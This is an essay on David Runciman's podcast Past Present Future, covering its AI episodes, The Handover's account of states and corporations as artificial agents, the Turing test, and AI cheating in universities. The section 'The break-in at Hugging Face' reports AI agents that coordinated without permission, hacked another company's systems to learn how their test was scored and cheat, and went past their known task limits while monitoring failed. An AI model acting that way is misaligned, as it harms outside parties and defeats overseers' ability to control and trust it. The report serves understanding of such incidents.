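# David Runciman's podcast Past Present Future and its episodes on AI

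## The podcast and its AI episodes from 2023 to 2026

*Past Present Future* is a history-of-ideas podcast that the British political theorist David Runciman has hosted since April 2023. Most of its more than 340 episodes concern politics, philosophy, books and films, but at least a dozen deal with artificial intelligence (AI) or older ideas about thinking machines. Runciman approaches AI through the history of political thought, where philosophers have argued for centuries about the state, another thing that people made and then had to obey.

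### The host

Runciman, born in 1967, spent his academic career at Cambridge, where he held a chair in politics and ran the politics department from 2014 to 2018. His first book, *Pluralism and the Personality of the State* (1997), grew out of his doctoral thesis. He followed it with an article, "Is the State a Corporation?" (2000), and an edition, prepared with Magnus Ryan, of the legal historian F. W. Maitland's writings on the state, the trust and the corporation. Much of this early work is about whether an organisation can be a person, with a will and duties that are not simply those of its members. His better-known books, including *The Confidence Trap* (2013) and *How Democracy Ends* (2018), are about democracy. In *The Handover* (2023), he returned to the earlier question and added AI to it.

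He has also written for the *London Review of Books* since 1996. From 2016 to 2022 he hosted *Talking Politics*, a current-affairs podcast of more than 300 episodes, with the political economist Helen Thompson. In April 2024 he decided to give up his Cambridge post and work on *Past Present Future* full-time. The university later made him an honorary professor.

### Format and size

Runciman announced the podcast in *Introducing Past Present Future*, promising a new episode every Thursday in partnership with the *London Review of Books*. In the first full episode of *Past Present Future*, released on 27 April 2023, he talked to the novelist Ian McEwan about Italo Calvino's *The Watcher*. Most episodes since have been interviews of about an hour. The others are solo talks, a format he carried over from an earlier series. In *History of Ideas*, he promised one such talk a month on a great political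 essayist, beginning with Montaigne.

At the end of February 2024, Runciman went from one episode a week to two, starting with a series on American presidential elections. Since then he has organised most of the podcast into themed series, which last from a fortnight to several months. Their subjects include bad ideas, revolutionary ideas, political novels and films, historical what-ifs and famous trials. He records some episodes in front of an audience, often after a film screening.

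A paid tier, PPF+, began in March 2024. According to the podcast's *Join PPF+* page, subscribers pay £5 a month or £50 a year for 24 bonus episodes and an ad-free version. Several of Runciman's conversations about AI, including the one most directly about where the technology is heading, are available only to subscribers.

In mid-May 2026, the directory Play Podcasts listed 305 episodes of Runciman's *Past Present Future* (2023), totalling roughly 290 hours. *Can Universities Survive?*, the episode of 15 November 2026, is number 344 on the podcast's website. The total released is probably higher, since the website's numbering had reached only 291 when Play Podcasts listed 305 episodes. A banner on the podcast's home page in October 2026 reported 5 million downloads.

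### The AI episodes

Past Present Future turned to AI a month after its launch. In the episode *AI*, released on 25 May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the writer John Lanchester discussed ChatGPT and the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its written answers from a human's. That September, Runciman talked to the political philosopher Lea Ypi about *The Handover*, in which he argues that people gave much of their power to states and corporations centuries before AI. He returned to the subject twice in the autumn of 2026. First, he and the political theorist Duncan Bell made a series on the history of transhumanism, the view that humans can and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Then, in *Can Universities Survive?*, he asked the political philosopher Paul Sagar what AI has done to the student essay,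 and offered the last part of the transhumanism series to subscribers only.

| Date | Episode or series | Guest | Question in the description, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2023 | AI: Can the Machines Really Think? | Gary Marcus, John Lanchester | If chatbots are not thinking, what are they doing? |
| 7 September 2023 | The Handover | Lea Ypi | How will AI change people's relations with the corporate machines that rule them? |
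| By 21 April 2024 (PPF+) | The History of Freedom: listeners' questions | Lea Ypi | Is anyone free inside a computer simulation? |
| 22 September 2024 | Thinking About Thinking Machines: *Metropolis* | Shannon Vallor | Who gains and who loses from a war on the machines? |
| 26 September 2024 | Thinking About Thinking Machines: "Franchise" | Shannon Vallor | Have Isaac Asimov's warnings about democracy come true? |
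| 29 September 2024 | Thinking About Thinking Machines: *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* | Shannon Vallor | What does the electric sheep mean? |
| Early October 2024 | Thinking About Thinking Machines: *Monk & Robot* | Shannon Vallor | What would it be for a robot to "wake up"? |
| Early October 2024 (PPF+) | Bonus to Thinking About Thinking Machines | Shannon Vallor | Where is AI really heading, once the hype is set aside? |
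| 6 July 2025 | The History of Bad Ideas: Value-Free Tech | Shannon Vallor | Why do people accept that technology is never at fault? |
| 13 May 2026 | Where Are We Going? The Future of Work | Sarah O'Connor | How is AI changing the work people do? |
| 14 May 2026 (PPF+) | The Future of Work, part 2 | Sarah O'Connor | Are machines growing more like people, or people more like machines? |
| From 7 October 2026 | The History of Transhumanism (last part on PPF+) | Duncan Bell | How has transhumanism shaped the world? |
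| 4 November 2026 | Can Universities Survive? AI vs Higher Education | Paul Sagar | What are universities for if AI writes better essays than students? |

The AI in the first and last of these episodes is the large language model, the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train such a model on very large amounts of text. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real word more likely. This is repeated an enormous number of times, and further training then teaches the model to answer users' questions. To write, the finished model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the step, which can produce an essay or a longer work. *AI and the Future of Universities* (Borthwick, Kay and colleagues, 2025) credits one of its eight chapters to ChatGPT.

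The podcast's website gives each episode an audio player and a paragraph of description, but no transcript. The listening app Metacast, which carries Past Present Future's *Where Are We Going?* (2026) and the rest of the catalogue, advertises in-app transcripts of every episode. The podcast also has a free newsletter with clips and reading suggestions, which reached its 65th issue in September 2026, according to Past Present Future's *Newsletters* page.

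A description is good evidence of who took part and what Runciman wanted to ask, but poor evidence of what anybody answered. Some of the questions also presuppose an answer. For example, the Past Present Future description includes the question of why the Turing test is "such a bad judge" of machine intelligence, which assumes that it is one. The speakers' own books, articles and transcribed interviews are safer sources for their views. One useful interview for Runciman's views is *Lewis-Runciman transcript*, in which Lewis and Runciman (2023) discussed *The Handover* two months after it came out, in the week that the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its head, Sam Altman.

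### Thinking machines in fiction

The podcast's longest run of AI episodes is "Thinking About Thinking Machines", from September and October 2024. Runciman's guest throughout was Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh. She directs the university's Centre for Technomoral Futures and, according to On Wisdom's *Shannon Vallor* page, used to be a visiting researcher and AI ethicist at Google.

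Vallor had just published *The AI Mirror* (2024). According to the summary on New Books Network, its central image is of AI as a mirror. Companies build AI systems from records of what people have already said and done, so the systems reflect human errors and biases back at their users, and they point towards the past when people need something new. The image works well for bias, since a model that has learned from prejudiced text will tend to repeat the prejudice. But language models also constantly put words together in new orders, so the image is less apt for invention, where past text supplies the material but does not determine everything a model produces.

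The series, *Thinking About Thinking Machines*, was about stories. Runciman began with Fritz Lang's silent film *Metropolis* (1927), in which the workers who run a city's machines live underground and its rulers live in towers above them. An inventor gives a robot the face of Maria, a woman the workers trust, and the robot incites them to wreck the machines, which floods their own homes. Runciman's question about winners and losers in a war on machines presumably refers to the fact that the workers have the most reason to hate the machinery but also depend on it most.

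Asimov's short story "Franchise" (1955) is closest to Runciman's own field. It imagines the American presidential election of 2008, in which a giant computer, Multivac, selects one representative citizen, questions him, and works out from his answers how the whole country would have voted. The citizen is proud of having exercised his right, although he has not chosen anybody. Runciman asked whether the story's predictions or warnings had come true, and why Asimov's picture of the future was so reactionary. The prediction failed, since some 130 million Americans voted in 2008. The warning is harder to dismiss, because the story describes power being handed over while the ceremony of democracy continues and voters don't notice the loss.

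The series moved from power to the line between human and machine with Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), the novel on which the film *Blade Runner* was based. Its hero, Rick Deckard, is paid to hunt and kill escaped androids that look and talk like people. He identifies them with an empathy test, which measures bodily reactions to questions, many of them about cruelty to animals. Turing's test judges whether answers are convincing, but conversation alone would not give these androids away, so Dick's test checks for feeling. Deckard himself looks after an electric sheep, because living animals have become rare and expensive, and he hides from his neighbours that it is a machine.

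The last two books, Becky Chambers's *Monk & Robot* novellas (2021 and 2022), contain no war. Their robots became conscious in factories long ago, declined to keep working and left for the wilderness, and the humans let them go. When a robot returns, it wants to find out what people need. In *Thinking About Thinking Machines*, Runciman proposed to discuss what robots could teach humans about care and where robots might fit in a neurodiverse world. He also promised to compare robots with octopuses, whose intelligence evolved very far from that of humans.

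These works are weak evidence about AI, because Lang, Asimov and Dick had never encountered a machine that could hold a conversation, and Chambers was not trying to forecast one. They are better evidence of what people have expected and feared from such machines, which is a reasonable subject for a podcast on the history of ideas. Subscribers got two further episodes, one on Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and one in which Runciman and Vallor discussed real systems and tried to separate fact from hype.

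### Freedom, blame and work

Ypi discussed AI on the podcast for a second time in the spring of 2024, in a bonus episode of a series on the history of freedom. She and Runciman took listeners' questions on AI, online surveillance and brains in vats. In the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment, a computer feeds a living brain the signals it would get from a body, and the brain cannot tell the difference. Whether someone in this position is free depends on the definition of freedom. If being free means meeting no obstacle to what one wants, a person in a pleasant simulation might be entirely free. In the republican tradition, which Ypi and Runciman had covered in an earlier episode, being free means not living at the mercy of somebody else. By that standard the person is unfree however pleasant the simulation is, because whoever runs the computer could change it at any moment. The same reasoning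 applies to anyone whose work or benefits depend on a system that its owner can alter without asking.

Vallor returned on 6 July 2025 for an episode of "The History of Bad Ideas" about the idea that technology has no values of its own, so that any harm is the fault of whoever uses it. Runciman planned to follow the idea from Silicon Valley into arguments over gun laws and nuclear weapons, according to the episode description quoted in the blog post *Hosted by David Runciman* (2025). The description does not mention AI by name; the connection to AI comes from Vallor's book.

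The idea has some merit, because one tool can serve opposite purposes, and a person who chooses to do harm should not be able to pass the blame to a manufacturer. But designers also shape how a tool is used, by making some uses easy and others awkward before any user arrives. Developers of language models have even more influence, because they choose the text a model learns from and the kinds of answer that further training rewards. If *The AI Mirror* is right that these systems reproduce the biases in their data, a user can get a prejudiced answer to an innocent question, and it makes no sense to blame the user for that.

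In the episode of 13 May 2026, Runciman talked about work with Sarah O'Connor, who writes about employment for the *Financial Times* and was about to publish *We Are Not Machines*. He asked her first what work is for and what changed when efficiency became the main measure of human labour, and then what AI is doing to jobs. Employers were timing and measuring people as if they were equipment long before they could buy software to replace them, and a job that managers have already reduced to measurable steps is easier to automate. Part 2, for subscribers, was about people and machines working side by side and which is coming to resemble the other.

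In 2023, the description of the Marcus and Lanchester episode included the phrase "coming jobs apocalypse". By 2026, Runciman was asking what kind of work people would be doing.

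## The Handover: states and corporations as artificial agents

Lea Ypi questioned Runciman on the podcast on 7 September 2023 about *The Handover*, which had just come out. According to the description of Past Present Future's *The Handover* (2023), they discussed whether anyone can change or control the modern state, and whether it can be anything other than capitalist. The question about AI and corporate power comes last, which fits the book, because Runciman thinks people cannot tell what AI will do to them until they understand the artificial agents they already live among. An artificial agent is something made by humans that can take decisions and act on them, and his main examples are states and corporations.

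### Hobbes's artificial man

Runciman starts from Thomas Hobbes, who published *Leviathan* in 1651, soon after the Thirty Years War and the English Civil War. Hobbes argued that if life is only a motion of limbs that starts from some part inside, then a machine that moves itself by springs and wheels, as a watch does, has an artificial life. He described the heart as a spring, the nerves as strings and the joints as wheels. He thought human skill could go further and imitate a human being, and that the result is the state, which is bigger and stronger than a natural man and exists to protect him.

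When Lewis and Runciman discussed this passage in November 2023, Runciman said that the first line of *Leviathan* calls the state a robot, or in Hobbes's word an automaton. This slightly simplifies the text. Hobbes used "Automata" for watches and similar engines, and a few lines later called the state "an Artificiall Man".

Runciman (2023) was more careful in *The Handover*. He quoted the passage in full and then tried out several descriptions of the state. He thought it was not really a robot, because nobody can see or touch it, but was a bit like an algorithm, a way of organising information to produce certain results. The historian George Dyson had gone further and read Leviathan as a forerunner of networked artificial intelligence. Runciman thought this didn't fit, because Hobbes never credited the state with intelligence. Hobbes thought crowds and parliaments tended to be stupider than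 their members, and he wanted a machine that would still work with a fool in charge.

The ability to act remains. Hobbes called the state an artificial person, and "person" once meant a mask. An actor speaks, but the audience attributes the words to the character. Similarly, ministers sign for a loan, but the country owes the money, even after those ministers have died.

This distinction between thinking and acting lets Runciman compare states with AI without claiming that a state has a mind. A thermostat turns on the heating without thinking. Groups of people vary more, because some also decide together what to do. His example is a management-training exercise in which a team has to cross an imaginary river on a few pieces of paper. The members have to agree on a plan as well as combine their strength. Slaves hauling stone for a pyramid also acted as a collective body, but they had no say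 in what it did.

### The two Singularities

States and corporations resemble robots mostly in how they work. They outlive the people in them, follow rules, and carry out decisions on a scale no individual could. Runciman told Lewis that democracy is an algorithm, with inputs and outputs. He also regards the impersonality of these machines as a virtue. American presidents come and go while the state carries on, and he thought Donald Trump dangerous because Trump was making the state personal.

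The other resemblance is that modern states and corporations can be copied. Denmark and South Korea have little in common except a kind of state and economy that works in both places, so Runciman infers that there is a blueprint that doesn't depend much on who uses it. He does not count ancient Rome as a robot, though it was powerful and lasted for centuries, because nobody could easily set up another one elsewhere.

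Runciman calls the resulting change in human life the First Singularity. The modern state dates from the seventeenth century and the modern corporation from the eighteenth and nineteenth. Over the past two centuries, economic growth took off and life expectancy more than doubled. Futurists talk about "the Singularity" as a coming moment when machines will alter what it is to be human, and Runciman replies that something comparable has already happened. The Second Singularity is the transformation that thinking machines may bring. The Irish Times (2023) described the First Singularity as the power that science gave people over nature, which leaves out the states and corporations that are central to the idea. Runciman's causal claim is fairly modest, since he writes only that states and corporations "facilitated" the change. Growth took off long after Hobbes's lifetime, so the modern state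 cannot have been enough on its own.

States and corporations brought enormous gains, including less poverty and disease, more peace and far more wealth. They also produced world wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage. They then built or paid for AI, which is arriving in a world they already run. This leads to Runciman's main conclusion, which he put most bluntly to Lewis. The four dangers that people who study human extinction worry about most (AI, climate change, engineered disease and nuclear war) are all in the hands of states and corporations. If killer robots ever do come for us, he said, it will be because people lost control of their political and economic machines.

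He used climate change to illustrate the implications. He cited an estimate, without vouching for it, that 100 corporations are responsible for about 70% of carbon emissions, mostly indirectly. He said that changing the habits of billions of people is very hard, while rewiring 100 corporations is only "very, very political". But the indirect emissions come largely from fuel that customers burn, so rewiring the corporations would also require changing those habits.

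The comparison is older than the book. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, had already argued that corporations are artificial intelligent agents that people share the world with. He thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small. Runciman gave a talk to AI researchers, *States, corporations, thinking machines* (2017), six years before *The Handover*. The book mainly adds the history and a more worried view of where the comparison leads.

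### The firing of Sam Altman

Lewis began the conversation by asking why OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman the previous Friday, 17 November 2023. Runciman answered that OpenAI was itself a slightly weird robot. It had started as a non-profit research institution and later added a profit-making business underneath, and its directors had a duty to the mission, not to shareholders. By Runciman's count, three of the six directors had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and they feared that AI might kill everyone. They needed a fourth vote for a majority, and they got it. Runciman said that Altman would have been fired even if he were the smartest person in the world.

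Altman was back five days later. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Most of the directors who had voted against Altman left the board.

The votes therefore explain the firing but not the outcome. The formal rules let four people dismiss Altman, but that power was of little use once the staff could leave for Microsoft. Runciman could reply that it took another corporation to defeat the board, since the employees' threat was credible only because Microsoft could absorb them. That is a fair point, but the strength of an impersonal machine, in his account, is that it works whoever is in charge, and OpenAI apparently could not manage without Altman. Lewis had asked what OpenAI was worth without him, and her question was a better guide to that week than the board's vote count.

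### Four objections

Oliver Eagleton, an editor at the *New Left Review*, was the book's harshest reviewer. Eagleton (2023), in *David Runciman’s armchair politics*, published in the *New Statesman* two weeks before the Ypi episode, complained of a chatty style that hides a lack of rigour and a detachment that amounts to political quietism. He read Runciman as answering no to the sort of question Ypi asked, because the state cannot be made to belong to the people without ceasing to be a state, so they had better get used to it. Eagleton also objected that Runciman never defines "artificial" and often seems to mean only "collective", and he asked who the "we" in the subtitle are. Indians under British rule had control of their lives taken from them rather than handing it over to a state, a process Eagleton called "a smash-and-grab".

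Some of this criticism is mistaken. Runciman lists colonial exploitation among the horrors on the fourth page of his introduction, and he wants to rewire 100 corporations, so he is not really a quietist. But the objection about "we" is strong. If states and corporations served some people at the expense of others from the start, then asking whether humans will keep control of AI is too vague, because most humans never controlled the earlier machines. Runciman does write that people will have to "pick sides", but his sides are different kinds of artificial agent, while Eagleton's are classes.

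Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, objects to the analogy from the opposite direction. He argues in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that corporations think with human minds and inherit their limits. They are superhuman at work that can be divided among thousands of people, such as designing an airliner, but not at work that has to happen inside one head. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have done little better at Go than pick its best player. A corporation also can't think faster than its staff or redesign their brains, and the staff may refuse to do something monstrous. An AI might have none of these limits. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who says corporations are the real danger must first show that superintelligent AI is harmless or unlikely.

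Runciman agrees with the premise. He writes that "the state is no smarter than the rest of us" and that its superpower is action. He could add that corporations have found a way round the limit, since Google's DeepMind beat the best Go player in the world in 2017 by building a program. But this supports Yudkowsky at least as much, because a company that owns something cleverer than all its employees may not be able to control it. Speaking to Lewis, Runciman treated losing control of the robots as a by-product of losing control of institutions. He is less confident in the book's introduction, where he calls machines that start taking decisions for themselves the more frightening possibility.

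The philosopher Christian List has done the most to make the comparison exact. A group can reach a decision that most of its members reject, as he and Philip Pettit showed in earlier work. Suppose three directors of an AI company vote on a new model:

| | Is the model risky? | If it is risky, should we delay it? | Should we delay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
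| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's positions contradict each other even though each director's views are consistent. To act coherently, the board must either delay the model, which two of the three directors oppose, or give up a premise that two of the three accept, so its view cannot match the majority's on every question. This example supports Runciman better than his remark to Lewis that everyone has come out of a meeting wondering how the group reached its decision.

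List (2021) applied this thinking to AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Corporations and some AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals, and either can cause harm that is hard to blame on any individual. List suggested that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have engineered it to respond to moral reasons, or if someone has agreed in advance to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that moral AI is too much to demand of current engineering and that there are other ways to check a system's quality. Runciman has a related worry that people fail to hold states and corporations responsible for their choices. He could use List's second condition without deciding whether an AI can be moral.

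The political scientist Henry Farrell accepts the comparison between AI and institutions but doesn't think it makes AI an agent. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) called it "fundamentally misconceived" to discuss large models as intelligent agents. They see a model as closer to a library, a market or a bureaucracy, which lets people use what other people know. In *AI as social technology* (2026), Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi explained that these technologies work by compressing information. A price reduces everything that went into making a product to one number, a census does something similar for a population, and a language model does it for an enormous body of text. These summaries all lose detail, and somebody usually suffers as a result. Farrell and Shalizi date the Singularity to the Industrial Revolution, much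 as Runciman does, but they think neither bureaucracies nor today's AI systems have intentions, though people have long imagined that they do.

Runciman thinks that states and AI systems are both agents, and Farrell thinks that neither is. Some of the disagreement is about what "agent" means. Runciman's artificial person is a mask, and a mask has no intentions either. Runciman could say that an agent in his sense only has to produce decisions that take effect, which a bureaucracy does. Farrell's account explains very well what happens when someone asks a chatbot a question. It explains less well how AI systems work for days towards a goal, and in July 2026 some of those systems did something that libraries do not do.

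### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month AI agents at OpenAI, which Altman still ran, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what was meant to be an isolated environment. Nobody had told them to attack another company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but went ahead anyway.

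On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the business OpenAI Group PBC, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its conduct is a public nuisance. He also alleges that it admitted to investigators more than 80 cases of losing control of agents in testing, when it had disclosed 27. The case illustrates Runciman's theme well because a state is suing two corporate bodies over the actions of AI agents.

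It was partly a failure of the machines, which knew the limits of their task and ignored them. They also organised themselves. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent assigning work to many others, and some agents risking their own test results to get information for the rest. This is Runciman's river exercise without people, and it comes close to a group agent made of AI. The incident also counts against what he told Lewis, because people did lose control of the robots for a few days, while the company and the state around them were working more or less normally.

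The evidence against the company is stronger. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI took a week to find out what its agents had done, that its monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test, and that the agents behaved worst when given tasks that might be impossible and a lot of time to work on them. People at OpenAI had chosen those conditions. The company conceded that it could have acted on some of the early signals. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reported that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

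OpenAI's defence is that every major AI lab has the same problem. A spokesman told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appears to single the company out. The defence has some merit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, the research group that employs two of the three independent investigators, has documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. If everyone's agents misbehave, bad management at OpenAI cannot be the whole explanation. But that is a poor reason to leave the matter to the companies. Farrell would probably blame them too. In an interview with Sahay (2026), *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, he criticised AI labs for fixating on the alignment of new intelligent beings while neglecting basic cybersecurity.

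The state acted late. California sued under an unfair business practices law and the old doctrine of nuisance, four months after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI unless the court counts a great many violations. The other remedies matter more. Bonta wants the company to surrender any profits from the alleged practices, and he wants court orders that would force it to change how it works. This is close to Runciman's suggestion to Lewis that the way to deal with the oil companies is to change how the corporation works rather than try to change human nature.

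## Judging a mind by its writing: the Turing test and the student essay

California is judging OpenAI's agents by what they did, but most people who deal with an AI system see only what it writes. Two episodes of the podcast are about how much a piece of writing can prove about whoever, or whatever, produced it. Runciman discussed the Turing test with Gary Marcus and John Lanchester in May 2023, and the student essay with Paul Sagar in November 2026.

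### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he thought too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version that became standard, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human being.

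The interrogator may ask about anything, and Turing's sample questions cover poetry, chess and arithmetic. When asked to add 34957 to 70764, his imaginary witness pauses for 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by 100. Turing may have included the error on purpose, since he explained later in the paper that a machine would make deliberate mistakes because perfect arithmetic would reveal it as a machine.

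Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about a billion bits of storage (125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. This was a forecast for the year 2000, though people have often treated it as the test's pass mark.

Turing accepted that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a human and so lose the game. This didn't trouble him, because his argument was only that a machine that wins should be given the benefit of the doubt about its intelligence. Marcus rejects that argument.

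### Marcus's objection

Marcus had been criticizing the test for years before Runciman invited him. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, convinced 33% of the judges in a contest that it was human. Its replies were largely canned, and when it couldn't handle a question it made a joke or changed the subject. Marcus told WFDD, an American radio station, that the contest was "kind of a gullibility test". He suggested that a machine should instead watch an episode of a series such as *Breaking Bad* and answer questions about what the characters wanted and why. Marcus (2017) complained in *Am I Human?* that the public still saw passing the test as the point at which machines would be truly intelligent.

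Lanchester, a novelist who also writes about economics, argued in a 2015 essay on robots for the *London Review of Books* that the effect of automation on ordinary people would depend on who owned the machines. This is close to Runciman's worry about corporations, and it probably explains why a conversation about Turing also covered jobs.

### A machine passes

The best trial of the test so far came two years after the episode. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, a judge chatted with a human and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to choose the human. The study mainly tested two large language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa 3.1. For comparison, it also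 included OpenAI's GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each took the test with two different prompts. One gave only background information and an instruction to convince the judge that the model was human. The other added a character to play, a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and doesn't know very much. The table shows how often the judges correctly picked the human, so a lower figure means the machine did better.

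| Machine | Undergraduate judges | Prolific judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, in character | 31% | 24% |
| LLaMa 3.1, in character | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 72% | 58% |
| LLaMa 3.1, no character | 74% | 53% |
| ELIZA | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 83% | 75% |

Over all 1,023 games, judges who faced GPT-4.5 in character took it for the human 73% of the time, much worse than if they had tossed a coin. Turing's forecast that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time also came true, about 25 years late. With a character to play, both models easily fooled enough judges in both groups to meet that forecast. Without one, they still met it among the Prolific judges but narrowly missed it among the undergraduates.

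In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus said he thought five minutes with an untrained judge was a low bar, and that ELIZA had beaten ChatGPT when ChatGPT had no character to play. This is true only of GPT-4o, which ELIZA beat by just 23% to 21%. GPT-4.5 without a character did better than ELIZA, although the difference was not statistically significant.

But even near equality is a problem for the test. The judges found GPT-4o and ELIZA about equally human, though only GPT-4o could write computer programs and explain a physics problem. Some chose ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic and they expected an AI to be polite. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen concluded that the test measures how humanlike a machine is,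 and that intelligence is no longer enough to seem human. Marcus's claim that it is a poor test of intelligence still holds, and their data are some of the best evidence for it.

His doubts about AI have lasted less well. In the same article he wrote that current systems lacked a good deal of reasoning, planning and common sense. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (2026) published the proof and a computer-checked version in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November, also with AI. Systems that can do this can reason, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face could also plan, since they divided the work among themselves.

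Whether machines have common sense is harder to settle with a theorem. Marcus bet that no 2025 system would come close to human performance on a full version of his television test, which he thought would cost $25 million or $50 million to build and run properly. Nobody had built it, so the bet remained open.

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguished people who think language models have passed the Turing test and are therefore intelligent, people who think they have passed but aren't intelligent, and people who think they haven't passed. Marcus belongs more or less in the second group. By November 2025 he had told Communications of the ACM that language models "pretty arguably" do pass, and he was worried about the consequences because people tell these machines their most private details. The test is more useful for identifying such risks than for deciding whether machines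 think. A result like Jones and Bergen's is very good evidence that a machine can deceive a stranger for five minutes, but weak evidence that it thinks. Anyone who wants to argue that AI is intelligent can now cite the mathematics instead of the Turing test.

### Turing's oral exam

Turing's paper connects his test with universities. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that examiners already play his game, but with one witness instead of two, when they hold a viva voce, an oral exam to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner asking a witness why their sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not to a winter's day, which would scan just as well. The witness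 answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

Turing based his case on what the sonnet's author could say about it afterwards, not on the sonnet itself. Many university courses, by contrast, had come to rely on the essay alone.

### What Sagar can't prove

The episode with Sagar, released on 4 November 2026, belonged to a series on the troubles of universities. Runciman asked what had changed in the previous year, how AI was corroding trust between teachers and students, and whether universities were equipped to respond. Sagar, who teaches political theory at King's College London, had published an essay on the subject in the online magazine *UnHerd* that March, in which he called the threat to universities "existential" (Sagar 2026).

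He began with the problem of detecting AI-written essays. Plagiarism software looks for copied passages, and a chatbot's essay contains none. Programs that claim to recognise AI writing miss some of it and flag some human writing. Sagar thought he could often spot it himself by its tone of arch confidence, which takes years of reading to acquire and which no undergraduate should have. Then a colleague pointed out the toupée fallacy, in which someone thinks all toupées look bad because he notices only the bad ones. Sagar likewise catches only the students who cheat badly, and even then he has only a hunch, so the student can deny cheating.

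Researchers at the University of Reading submitted AI-generated work to their own university's assessments, and 94% of it went undetected, according to DESIblitz. They described the experiment as a kind of Turing test. Unlike Jones and Bergen's judges, examiners are experts on the subject, but they don't expect half the scripts to come from a machine, and they can't ask the writer questions.

Establishing how many students cheat is harder. In *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, Newton used a version of the list experiment, in which people report how many statements on a list apply to them without saying which. Comparing the totals from lists with and without an embarrassing statement gives an estimate of how many people it applies to, without identifying them. He estimated that 22% of the students he surveyed had cheated in 2023–24. The Russell Group's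 24 research universities have several hundred thousand undergraduates between them. According to DESIblitz, they penalised about 700 undergraduates for misusing AI that year and more than 2,000 the next. The two samples are different, and Newton's figure may include cheating without AI, but the gap is too wide for these differences to explain all of it.

Most student use of AI isn't cheating. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reported on a poll of 1,054 British undergraduates from December 2025. It found that 94% had used AI to help with assessed work, most often to have a concept explained (61%) or an article summarised (49%). Only 12% had put AI-generated text straight into their work, though that was up from 3% two years earlier. Sagar might find it encouraging that only 25% of arts and humanities students thought AI content would get a good grade in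 their subject, compared with 42% of all students.

Students' trust has suffered too. In the same survey, 42% of students named the risk of being accused of cheating as a reason to use AI less. One worried constantly about detection software despite never having used AI to write an assignment, and another described avoiding certain words. Their concern is reasonable. If 120 of 1,000 essays contained pasted AI text, and a detector caught 80% of those but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would flag 96 essays correctly and 44 incorrectly, so nearly a third of the accusations would be false. Teachers are also under suspicion. Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*, reported that students can lose motivation when they know their teacher has used AI.

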